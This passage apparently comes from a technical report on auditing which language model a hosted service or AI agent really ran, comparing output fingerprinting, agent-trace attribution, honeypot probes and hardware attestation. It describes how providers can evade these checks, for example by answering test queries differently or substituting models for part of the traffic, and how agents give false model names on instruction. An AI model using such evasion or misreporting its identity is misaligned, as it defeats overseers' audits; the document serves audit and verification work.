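| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| The named model with a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

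With this budget, neither test could reliably detect an 8-bit copy. Both were good at detecting a hidden instruction, even though the model's weights were correct. The tests respond to anything that changes the answers, so after a failure an auditor still has to find out what changed.

The rank-based test also requires the reference model's own token probabilities, which limits it to open models that the auditor can run.

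### When an honest service fails

Differences in chips and serving software can change a model's output, so an auditor who treated any difference as proof that a service had substituted another model would fail honest services. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, with each service set to choose the most probable token every time, and ran the same open models on their own machines. None of the answers matched exactly.

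Statistical tests tolerate only some of this variation. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their three models on two kinds of NVIDIA chip and compared the outputs. The rank-based test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and model equality testing in 8% to 14%, when the rate for both should have been about 5%.

Formatting caused a worse false alarm. Hugging Face's Mistral service failed model equality testing in every trial because it left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. Restoring the space cut the failure rate to 21%. It is worth reading a few answers from both the service and the reference model before accusing anyone. An auditor can also run the reference model on several kinds of chip to see how much harmless variation to expect.

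Allowing for harmless variation makes small substitutions harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Exam scores were no more useful. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84% on a general knowledge test, against 78.17% for the original, and did better than the original on the GPQA science questions.

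Cai and colleagues also got much weaker results from model equality testing than its inventors did, although the two papers used similar prompts and answers of the same length. On smaller models, the test's power against 8-bit copies stayed below 20%. On larger ones, it fell to the level of chance when a fifth of the answers came from the copy. Cai and colleagues calculated chance levels by reshuffling the samples, which can reduce power somewhat, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The 77.4% figure is best read as the power the test can reach under good conditions.

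A provider may recognise test queries and treat them differently from customers' requests, so a pass applies only to the queries the auditor sent.

### Identifying a model with LLMmap

The wholesaler's M-2026-05 is a closed model, so an auditor can't run a reference copy. If the wholesaler bought access from a reseller, the auditor could use the provider's service as the reference. If the provider is the suspect, there may be no independent copy. Comparing outputs with those from a cloud platform that also offers the model would help somewhat, but the provider supplies that copy too.

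An auditor can instead compare the service with many known models and see which it resembles most. LLMmap, the fingerprint test that Zhang and colleagues used on unofficial resellers, works this way. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, wanted questions that different models answer differently but that one model answers in much the same way under any instructions. They started with about 50 and kept the eight that worked best together. The candidates included:

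- questions about the model itself, such as when its training data ends
- "Who created you?"
- harmful requests, because models refuse in characteristic words
- moral questions, such as whether racism is wrong
- sentences that mix several languages

A model's answers can help identify it even when they aren't true. Google's Gemma models decline to discuss their "internal architecture", a phrasing that no other model in the study used. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium gives its correct name, so the wrong answer helps distinguish the two.

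LLMmap converts each question and answer into a list of 2,048 numbers that represent their meaning and wording. A small neural network combines the eight lists and picks the most likely model. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 42 models, running each under 75 combinations of instructions, sampling settings and surrounding software. In tests on new combinations, the network picked the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with the first three.

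A second version of LLMmap can recognise new models without retraining. Its network turns the eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers, and the auditor looks for the nearest signature in a database. When the researchers left a model out of the training and only added its signature to the database, LLMmap recognised it 81.2% of the time. This is the more realistic figure for an auditor in 2026, because the original 42 models date from 2024 or earlier and new models usually come out after the network has been trained.

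Related models cause most of the confusion. LLMmap often misidentified Llama 3 70B as Smaug, a model that another company had built from it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a harder trial in which LLMmap had to match 22 modified models to their originals. It ranked the correct original first in five cases and in the top three in eleven. An auditor can therefore put more weight on a match that separates two unrelated families than on one that separates a model from a modified version of it.

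### Single-token fingerprints

Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57.

Bruckner's full test has ten such tasks, including a random city, a favourite colour and a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That makes 40 combinations of task and language. For each, the auditor records how often the model gives each answer. To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of answer *a* from the two models, and M(a) is the average of P(a) and Q(a), then:

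JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a))

The result is 0 if the two models give every answer equally often and 1 if they have no answer in common. The distance between two fingerprints is the average of these results over all 40 combinations.

In July 2026 Bruckner collected the fingerprints of 165 models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. Random variation typically put two halves of one model's answers 0.140 apart, compared with 0.463 for two different models.

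An auditor must choose a distance above which a service fails the audit. A stricter limit catches more substitutions but also fails more honest services. At the limit where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3%. This shared rate rose to 10.6% with eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 questions, and to 23.3% with one combination. An audit of 240 questions costs a few cents at most, because each answer is a single word.

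The method works on closed models, as long as the auditor trusts another source of the same model, such as the developer's own service. Changing the provider weakened it. The same model at two providers was typically 0.227 apart, and ten of 34 such pairs were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. This shows only that the ten pairs differed more than the most similar pairs of different models do, although Bruckner describes them as differing more than two distinct models typically do.

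The study also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model. That is as close as two halves of one model's answers are to each other. Writer may have built its model on Qwen, as Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi. Bruckner presents the match as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer, because their visible word comes after a longer hidden process. Auditors can't rely on the published error rates for agents that run on such models.

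### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Services that hide a model's reasoning often show a short summary of it beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a secret watermark in that summary. Unlike the other tests, the proposed system, SumMark, requires the provider to take part before any dispute begins.

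During set-up, the auditor uses a secret key to give each model its own list of words and word pieces, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use them slightly more often when it writes a summary. The model writes its final answer without the add-on. Anyone with the key can later count the listed words and word pieces in a summary and compare the total with the named model's usual count.

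Suppose M-2026-05's list covers 30% of the words in ordinary summaries. A 200-word summary without the watermark would contain about 60 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. If the disputed summary contained 90, it would be 4.6 standard deviations above the average, which would be strong evidence that the add-on for M-2026-05 had shaped it.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested SumMark on four small open models. With the threshold set to reject 1% of honest summaries, it detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematical tasks, 97.5% on general tasks and 100% on programming tasks. Deleting or reordering words made almost no difference, but translating the summaries into another language and back cut the average detection rate to 79%. In the worst case, the system accepted 62.9% of summaries from a substitute model trained to imitate the watermark.

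These results apply only to the summary. A provider may use separate systems for the summary and the answer, so the right model could write the summary while a different model approved the payment.

### Last month's record

Suppose the wholesaler's auditor tests the service on 10 July and it passes. The result is evidence about which model the service ran on 10 July, but the disputed approval dates from 9 June. The provider could have served a cheaper model in June and switched back before the test. A failure in July has the same weakness, because the provider may have started substituting the model on 1 July. Sending more queries in July would reduce sampling error, but it wouldn't show which model ran in June.

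Services change often enough for the gap to matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, using the token probabilities that some services return. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models. When the researchers asked two of the companies about the changes, both declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

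What an auditor can still do in July depends on what somebody saved in June:

| Test | What the auditor needs from the service | What the auditor compares it with | Use on a record from June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | about 250 answers to 25 prompts | samples from a trusted copy, or the service's own earlier answers | only with repeated answers saved in June |
| Rank-based test | one answer to each of 100 prompts | an open model on the auditor's machine | possible if the log contains full prompts and answers |
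| LLMmap | eight answers | a database of signatures | only with answers to its questions saved in June |
| Single-token fingerprint | 120 to 600 one-word answers | a trusted source of the same model | only with answers to its questions saved in June |
| SumMark | one reasoning summary | the auditor's secret key | possible if the provider had already added the watermark |

The rank-based test needs only one answer to each prompt, which is usually all an agent's log contains. An auditor could take 100 calls from early June and rank each logged answer among new answers the reference model gives to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues did not try it on old logs. The test would fail if the wholesaler had edited the answers, and it can't help with a closed model such as M-2026-05.

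SumMark is the only one of the five that can test a single past output. The wholesaler could still attach a genuine summary from another call, so the auditor would need other evidence that the summary and the approval belong together.

If a closed model has no watermark, somebody has to collect the evidence in advance. Gao and colleagues point out that their test can use the same service at an earlier date as its reference. The independent firm that saves M-2026-05's responses before the model is retired could start in May, use the first set as a baseline and repeat the same questions every night. It should also save and timestamp each night's answers, because an auditor may later want to run a better test on them.

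If the firm ran its test at 02:00 each night, the results on either side of the disputed approval would narrow down what could have happened:

| 02:00 on 9 June | 02:00 on 10 June | July | What the auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches May | matches May | matches May | no sign of a change, so tests in July are probably relevant to the approval |
| matches May | matches May | differs | the service changed after the approval, so tests in July may describe another model |
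| matches May | differs | differs | the service changed within 12 hours or so of the approval, on one side or the other |
| differs | differs | differs | the service had already changed, so the auditor should test the answers saved that week |

Testing every night makes a false alarm more likely over time. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 nights is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces this chance to 3%, but it also reduces the power of the 200-sample number test from 85% to about 39%. Doubling the samples to 400 raises the power to 83%.

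Cheaper tests make it practical to check more often. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that looks for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the model can change which token is more likely, so a few one-token answers reveal it. On a set of slightly altered models, the method matched tests that use token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only text output.

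A baseline shows whether the service has changed since May, but not whether the model in May was really M-2026-05. If the provider had substituted a cheaper model from the start, every nightly test would match. Ordinary updates can also change a fingerprint, and Bruckner didn't measure how much fingerprints change over several months.

The firm's questions may also go through a different account, region or server from the agent's requests. Even hourly tests would miss a fallback that lasted ten minutes or affected one request in a thousand. If the tests at 14:00 and 15:00 on 9 June both matched the baseline, M-2026-05 was probably still answering most requests at 14:02:31, but the auditor would have no direct evidence that it answered the one that approved the payment.

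## Identifying the model from an agent's actions

The wholesaler's log contains some of the agent's behaviour from 9 June, whereas no test in July can show directly which model answered that day. A trace is the sequence of an agent's actions and their results, usually with times. If M-2026-05 and a cheaper model handle invoices differently, the trace from 9 June is evidence of which one was running, even if nobody collected fingerprints in June.

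### What a trace can show

The model chooses most of an agent's actions, but other parts of the agent and its surroundings influence the same features:

| Feature | Example from an invoice agent | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of tools | looks up the supplier before reading the invoice | edited instructions, an unusual invoice |
| Format of arguments | writes "48200.00" instead of "EUR 48,200" | a changed tool description |
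| Reaction to errors | shortens a rejected value and tries again | an automatic retry by the harness |
| Timing | waits seven seconds between look-up and approval | a busy provider, a slow database |

Passive attribution compares an existing trace with traces from known models, so an auditor can use it on an old record if the record is detailed enough. Active probing gives the agent inputs that the auditor has chosen because models react to them differently. Probing tends to be more accurate, but an auditor can't use it on an old record.

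### Browser agents and their clicks

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested passive attribution on agents that use a web browser. They ran 14 models in one harness, Midscene.js, which sends screenshots to the model and turns its replies into clicks and keystrokes. Each model worked through 600 questions on Wikipedia and 450 shopping tasks on Amazon. A script in the page recorded every click, scroll, keypress and page change to the millisecond. The researchers turned each session into 41 numbers, such as the average gap between clicks and how far down the page the agent scrolled. They trained a classifier on half of the sessions and tested it on a quarter.

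They report F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of sessions attributed to a model that really came from it, and recall is the share of the model's sessions that the classifier found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the models' F1 scores. Random guessing among 14 models would score about 7%.

| Task | Macro F1 | Hardest model to identify | Easiest model to identify |
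|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (Wikipedia) | 79.4% | Qwen3.5-9B, 63.7% | Seed-2.0-Lite, 96.1% |
| FRAMES (Wikipedia) | 75.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 52.7% | Qwen3.5-27B, 97.4% |
| WebShop (Amazon) | 74.2% | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 45.4% | Seed-2.0-Lite, 93.4% |
| DeepShop (Amazon) | 72.6% | Gemma 4 26B, 57.6% | Qwen3.5-27B, 87.7% |

The "up to 96%" macro F1 in the paper's introduction is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one task. Across all 14 models, the classifier was correct about three times in four.

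The classifier relied mostly on timing, especially how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. Adding random delays made a classifier trained on undelayed sessions much less accurate. One trained on delayed sessions regained most of the lost accuracy by relying more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used.

The classifier relies heavily on timing, so it might have been recognising the provider's equipment instead of the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by running three open models on two kinds of serving software. A classifier trained on one kind still scored 83% to 84% on the other. They didn't vary the chips or the location of the servers, either of which could change the timing of a commercial service.

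Short traces are much harder to attribute:

| Page events observed | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 50 | 56% |
| 100 | 72% |
| whole session | 75% |

The disputed session in the wholesaler's log has three entries. The figures for page events don't apply exactly to tool calls, but three actions are very unlikely to identify a model. The auditor could combine all the agent's sessions from 9 June into a longer trace, but this would show only which model handled most of the day's invoices. The auditor could easily miss a fallback that affected only one of them.

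### Traces on someone else's server

The payment system receives the agent's requests but, unlike the wholesaler's harness, has no access to the prompts or the model's replies. Hugging Face was in the same position when an unknown agent attacked it in 2026. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) investigated how much a server can learn about such an agent. They built honeypots, decoy services that attract attackers, and had agents running 15 models attack them.

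The decoys offered passwords and keys, but the agent had to fill in forms to get them. One form asked for the name of the model. Others asked for a piece of writing, such as a log entry that explained a planned change. The researchers compared the writing with samples from each model, using sequences of two to five characters. They tried both kinds of evidence on two decoys:

| Evidence | Correct model, first decoy | Correct model, second decoy |
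|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gave | 88% | 90% |
| Writing style | 36% to 45% | 51% to 54% |
| Name if valid, otherwise writing style | 90% to 91% | 92% |

The ranges cover tests with familiar agents, with an unfamiliar harness and with an unfamiliar task. Identifying agents by writing style was far more accurate than random guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time, but the combined accuracy of about 90% comes mostly from agents that gave their own names.

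In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false model name, often that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models called themselves a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. Pasquini and colleagues therefore discarded names on a list of common false ones and took the first valid name that remained. This rule identified the correct model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for simply taking the first name the agent gave.

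The accuracy is surprising, because models are bad at naming themselves. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models for their names ten times each and got the exact name in only 20 of 250 answers. Agents probably do better because they can sometimes find their model's name in their prompt or settings, which a model without a harness can't do. If so, the agent is only repeating what the operator declared. When Pasquini and colleagues told six agents to give a false name, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. A classifier using writing style identified the model correctly in 77% of these runs, down from 81% without the instruction, although it already had samples from the same models, harnesses and task. A dishonest operator can therefore defeat self-naming, but not style classification, with one line of instructions.

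### Identifying the harness

The harness affects a trace too, and some of its effects don't depend on the model. Many harnesses hide passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it, and each has its own rules. Pasquini and colleagues put three credentials in a decoy's log and waited to see which one the agent used:

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
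|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | whole | shortened | whole | whole |
| Two-part token | shortened | whole | whole | whole |
| Three-part token | shortened | shortened | whole | whole |

An agent that tries to log in with a shortened two-part token is running on Hermes Agent, while one that uses the whole three-part token is running on OpenCode or Claude Code. To separate those two, the server delays its answer to a request by 150 seconds and records when the harness times out or moves on. It also checks whether requests arrive at once or one after another, because some harnesses run tool calls in parallel.

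These rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the evidence was something only the harness could have caused, and the rules were right every time. In most of the other runs, they relied on behaviour that the model could also have caused, for example by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

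An ordinary log might preserve similar evidence. Suppose the payment system's log from June shows that the invoice agent dropped slow requests after exactly 30 seconds, but the harness named in the wholesaler's record waits two minutes by default. The auditor would have good reason to ask whether that harness was running. The mismatch could still have a harmless explanation, such as an engineer having changed the time limit.

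### Probes that agents answer by acting

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, use errors as a probe. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so a string that one model copies easily may trip up another. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor asks the agent to copy an awkward string into a tool's argument, such as an identifier that contains an invisible character.
2. Some models produce badly formatted output, which the tool rejects.
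3. The harness returns the error message, and the model tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.
4. The auditor records the first result and the order of the attempted repairs.

The method compares how probable the whole sequence of actions is under each candidate model. Suppose that after a formatting error, a small model cuts the value short 70% of the time and, if that fails, cuts it again 60% of the time. For a larger model, the rates are 20% and 30%. Two cuts in a row then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the small model and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the larger one, so the sequence is 7 times as probable under the small model.

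Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five open models instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. Their method identified the model correctly 65.2% of the time with one string, 92.8% with ten and 96.0% with fifty. Accuracy with fifty strings fell to 77% when the researchers counted the repairs but ignored their order. The first result alone could not separate the two Llama 3 models or the two Qwen 2.5 models, because both models in each pair split text the same way.

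Ordinary logs may also contain errors and retries, but the reported accuracy depends on strings that Zhao and colleagues chose to cause them, such as invisible characters, which are rare in normal invoices. The signal may also disappear if the harness cleans up the text before it reaches the tool or stops after one failure. The study did not vary the harness, and its six models are much older than those an auditor would meet in late 2026.

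CAPTA, whose name is a play on CAPTCHA, identifies models by their preferences instead of their errors. When an agent requests data, the website first makes it answer multiple-choice questions, most of which have several reasonable answers. Asked to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 attempts and Kimi K2.6 picked the lion in all 20. Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the elephant and Gemini 3.7 Flash the zebra. The wording has to be neutral, because all four models always picked the lion when Yan and colleagues asked for the "most iconic symbol of Africa".

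For each candidate model, CAPTA multiplies the probabilities of the agent's answers, then picks the model with the highest product. With ten questions, it identified 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0%. Accuracy was lowest for Grok 4.5, at 93.4%, because CAPTA sometimes mistook it for Grok 4.6. In a separate test with seven models in four harnesses, it was right 99.7% of the time after 30 answers. These are the best results of any method here, but a service must deliberately ask the questions. The payment system could help identify the model behind a record from June only if it had asked such questions in June and kept the answers.

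AgentProv tests a narrower claim, that a service runs one particular model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, give the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three tools for creating a calendar entry. They do this 50 times in each of 20 situations, changing the order of the tools each time, and compare the choices with those of a trusted reference model. For each situation, the difference is:

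d = Σ (p(a) − q(a))²

p(a) is the share of the reference model's choices that went to tool *a*, and q(a) is the same share for the service. If the reference picks one tool 80% of the time and another 20%, while the service picks them 40% and 60%, then *d* is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. AgentProv adds up the differences over all 20 situations and uses shuffling to test whether the total could be due to chance, as model equality testing does.

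The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never reported a model as different from itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models, with OpenAI's own service as the reference. A full test takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar at typical prices.

AgentProv is also less sensitive to hidden instructions than the text-based tests. Wang and colleagues added three system prompts to each of five models without changing the weights. AgentProv wrongly rejected one of the 15 combinations, while model equality testing rejected ten and the rank-based test eight. AgentProv will therefore often miss hidden instructions, which is a weakness if an auditor wants to detect them. Of nine services sold through OpenRouter, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and model equality testing one. Nobody outside those services knows which model each one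 ran, so the results don't show which test was right.

A provider can evade AgentProv by substituting another model for only some requests. In one test, a service passed when the real model answered half of the requests. In another, a service passed when the real model answered 40%. Wang and colleagues accept that a rejection does not prove substitution, which is also true of the tests on text.

Research on coding agents also relies on probes. Pasquini and colleagues describe LIDAR, which gives a coding agent specially designed tasks and identifies the model from how the agent solves them. The tests covered 36 models and two harnesses. LIDAR could help a company check which model its coding tool uses today, but an auditor can't use it to find out which model wrote code that a programmer accepted last month. They also describe a passive method, Trace, which identified the right model family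 from an attacking agent's shell commands in 98% of sessions, but the tests covered only one model from each of seven families, in a single scenario.

The table compares the five main methods:

| Method | Evidence | Candidate models | Reported result | Use on a record from June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | clicks, keys and timing on web pages | 14 | 73% to 79% macro F1 | possible with a long, detailed trace and comparable reference traces |
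| Pasquini and colleagues | names, writing and harness effects on a decoy server | 15, plus 4 harnesses | about 90% for models, 92% for harnesses | only if the server recorded similar evidence in June |
| AgentTrace | errors and repairs | 6 | 96% with 50 strings | no |
| CAPTA | multiple-choice answers | 25 | 99% with 10 questions | only if a service asked the questions in June |
| AgentProv | choice between equivalent tools | one named model | 630 of 630 pairs told apart | no |

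### A different harness or an unknown model

These results come from conditions that the researchers chose, and accuracy can fall sharply when those conditions change. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated part of their study with a second harness, Browser Use, and six of the models. The classifier scored 80% to 83% when they trained and tested it on the same harness. It scored only 10% to 21% when they trained it on one harness and tested it on the other, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to 74% to 81%.

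Testing the classifier on a new task had a similar, though smaller, effect. Macro F1 fell to between 41% and 56% when the training and test tasks used the same website, and to between 26% and 30% when one used Wikipedia and the other used Amazon. The classifier had identified Qwen3.5-27B almost perfectly on the FRAMES questions, but when it was trained on the other set of Wikipedia questions, its F1 score for that model on FRAMES was about 2%.

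The wholesaler could run into this problem even if it is honest. If an auditor collects reference traces from M-2026-05 in July, after a harness update that runs tool calls in parallel, the June record will look different from those traces even if M-2026-05 produced it. The auditor needs traces from the June harness, with the same instructions and tools and similar invoices. The wholesaler can supply these conditions only if it kept the files its version pin refers to.

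A model's wording and preferences seem to depend less on the harness than its clicks and timing do. Pasquini and colleagues' analysis of writing style lost at most four percentage points on a harness it hadn't seen, and CAPTA worked in all four of its harnesses. This suggests that an invoice agent's written reasons for its decisions, if logged, may be more useful than the time between its actions.

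A classifier also needs samples from the model that was actually used, because most classifiers, like LLMmap, pick the closest candidate. If the auditor had samples from M-2026-05 and five possible substitutes, but the provider had used a seventh model, the classifier might well label the record M-2026-05.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could at least detect when a trace came from a new model. They left one model out of the training data at a time and measured how often a trace from that model looked less familiar than one from a known model. A perfect method would score 1 and a coin flip 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one task. But Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four tasks. On those tasks, its traces looked more familiar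 than those of known models more often than not.

AgentProv avoids this difficulty because it compares the service with one reference and doesn't need a list of substitutes. It can reject a model that nobody has fingerprinted, but it can't identify it.

### How many flagged records are false

Flags on traces, like failed fingerprint tests, are mostly false alarms when false model names are rare. Suppose the wholesaler has 10,000 records and 1% of them name the wrong model. A classifier catches 95% of these false records and wrongly flags 4% of the honest ones:

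| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model name | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Right model name | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| Total | 491 | 9,509 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 491 flagged records are false, or about 19%. The same calculation in general form is:

P(false | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99) ≈ 0.19

A false alarm rate of 4% is optimistic for passive attribution, because the browser classifier was wrong about one time in four. At that error rate, if the auditor flagged every record whose closest match differed from the model the record named, the auditor would flag about 2,475 of the 9,900 honest records. Even if the classifier still caught 95 of the false records, fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct.

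If other evidence, such as a reseller's history of substituting models, already suggested a 20% chance that the model name was wrong, a flag from the same classifier, which has a 4% false alarm rate, would raise that chance to about 86%. The auditor should settle on the 20% before seeing the classifier's result, since it is easy to find reasons for suspicion afterwards.

A second test helps only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates and is independent, about 85% of the records that both tests flag will be false. But two tests that rely on timing may fail together when the provider's servers are slow, and then the second flag adds almost no evidence.

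The absence of a flag is fairly reassuring in this example, because only 5 of the 9,509 unflagged records are false. It is less reassuring for a single disputed record, because a wholesaler that wanted to hide a substitution could edit the trace to look like M-2026-05's, and the classifier could not detect the edit.

Occasionally a trace contains something the named configuration could not have produced, such as a credential shortened in a way that only another harness uses. An auditor who has confirmed that harness's settings could treat this as strong evidence against the record. Most traces can justify further investigation but not a finding. If a classifier flagged the approval of 9 June, the auditor should ask the provider for its copy of the call before it is deleted, and check whether the harness had changed. The supplier could not reasonably claim from the flag alone that another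 model had approved the payment.

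## Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives more direct evidence of which model ran than testing outputs and traces does. A processor hashes the software its machine loads, then signs the hashes with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the provider had run M-2026-05 on such a machine in June and the wholesaler had saved the signed hashes, an auditor could check in July which software produced the approval.

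Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The computer's owner can switch the environment off but isn't supposed to be able to read or alter its contents. SPIRE, by contrast, gets a program's properties from an operating system that the owner controls. Vendors sell TEEs as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who want to keep their data secret, so evidence of which model ran is largely a by-product.

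### From start-up to a trusted connection

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an informational document from the IETF, name the roles in attestation. In the wholesaler's case they would be:

| Role | Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | produces evidence about itself | the provider's machine |
| Verifier | checks the evidence against reference values | a chip maker's service, or a program that the wholesaler runs |
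| Relying party | decides whether to act on the result | the wholesaler's harness, and later the auditor |
| Endorser | vouches for the hardware | the chip makers |
| Reference value provider | publishes the expected hashes | whoever publishes the serving software |

A session on 9 June could go as follows:

1. When the provider's machine starts, a program in read-only memory hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the software that serves the model.
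2. The processor adds each hash to a running value that software can extend but not overwrite.
3. The serving software creates a key pair for the session and keeps the private key in encrypted memory.
4. The wholesaler's harness sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
5. The processor signs a statement containing the running value, the challenge and the session's public key.
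6. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the signing key, and compares the running value with the published one.
7. If everything matches, the harness encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the session's private key can read it.

If rᵢ is the running value after component *i*, then:

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁, H(component i))

As in a hash-chained log, the final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.

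The challenge prevents the provider from replaying an old statement. Without it, the provider could save a genuine statement, change the software and present the saved statement later. The session key prevents the provider from getting a fresh statement from one unmodified machine but answering from another. Chutes' *end to end encrypted ai inference with post quantum cryptography* describes a service that covers both risks by putting a single hash of the challenge and the public key into the processor's statement. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes a similar link to the certificate that secures the connection. This link gives the customer good reason to believe that the connection ends inside the attested machine, and not just that a genuine machine exists somewhere.

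A large model does most of its calculations on graphics chips (GPUs), so a statement from the main processor isn't enough. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a different signing key into each of its current data-centre GPUs during manufacture. NVIDIA's verification service checks the GPU's report together with the main processor's measurements.

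The wholesaler also has to decide what to keep. In RFC 9334's passport model, the machine gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to each customer. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the customer, who forwards it to the verifier. The background-check model is better for a later dispute because the wholesaler receives the evidence itself. An auditor can check that evidence again in July, while a saved verdict shows only that the verifier accepted the evidence in June.

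### Extending the statement to the model

The hashes taken at start-up identify programs but not a model's weights, which a program loads later. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a service that covers the weights too. A start-up program checks the contents of the disk, and the serving program then hashes the weights and confirms that a given model name always has the same hash. The processor's statement covers the serving program, so an auditor who has read that program's source code knows that it made this check.

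Anyone can calculate the expected hash of an open model. A closed model's weights can stay secret, but its name then refers to a single hash. If M-2026-05 had the hash 52fe in May and 8d10 in June, outsiders would know that the provider had changed the weights, even if they couldn't inspect either version.

The statement must also cover the settings. The same weights can run at lower precision, with hidden instructions or behind a rule that sends some requests to another model. If the serving software reads any of these settings from an unhashed file, the provider can change those settings without changing the statement.

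Finally, each response needs its own signature. Many secure connections use a secret that both sides know. The wholesaler can then tell that an answer came from the attested machine, but can't prove it to the supplier, because the wholesaler also knows the secret and could have written the answer itself. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) includes signed messages in its protocol for private chat with a cloud model. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial service that returns a signed receipt with each response.

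The wholesaler could keep the following evidence. The values are invented and shortened:

Five items are saved once per session: the challenge chosen by the harness (4e19...), the full text of the statement signed by the processor and GPUs, the chip makers' certificates with revocation lists, the reference values as published on 9 June, and the public half of the session key (77b0...).

SAVED WITH EVERY RESPONSE
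  time               2026-06-09T14:02:30Z
  prompt             sha256:d3f8...
  answer             sha256:0b6e...
  model              M-2026-05, weights sha256:52fe...
  settings           sha256:9ac1...
  signature          by the session key, 61c7...
```

In July, the auditor would hash the saved prompt and answer, compare the results with the receipt and check the receipt's signature. The auditor would then check that the processor's statement contains the session key and trace the statement's signature back to the chip maker. The wholesaler controls its own log but couldn't have forged the receipt, because it never had the session's private key. However, the wholesaler could still have sent the same prompt twenty times and filed only the receipt it preferred.

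Receipts would also make the statistical tests more useful for old records. If the June receipt and the July service have the same hashes for weights, settings and serving software, the model has stayed the same, so the auditor can collect hundreds of new answers in July and apply the results to June.

### The cost in speed

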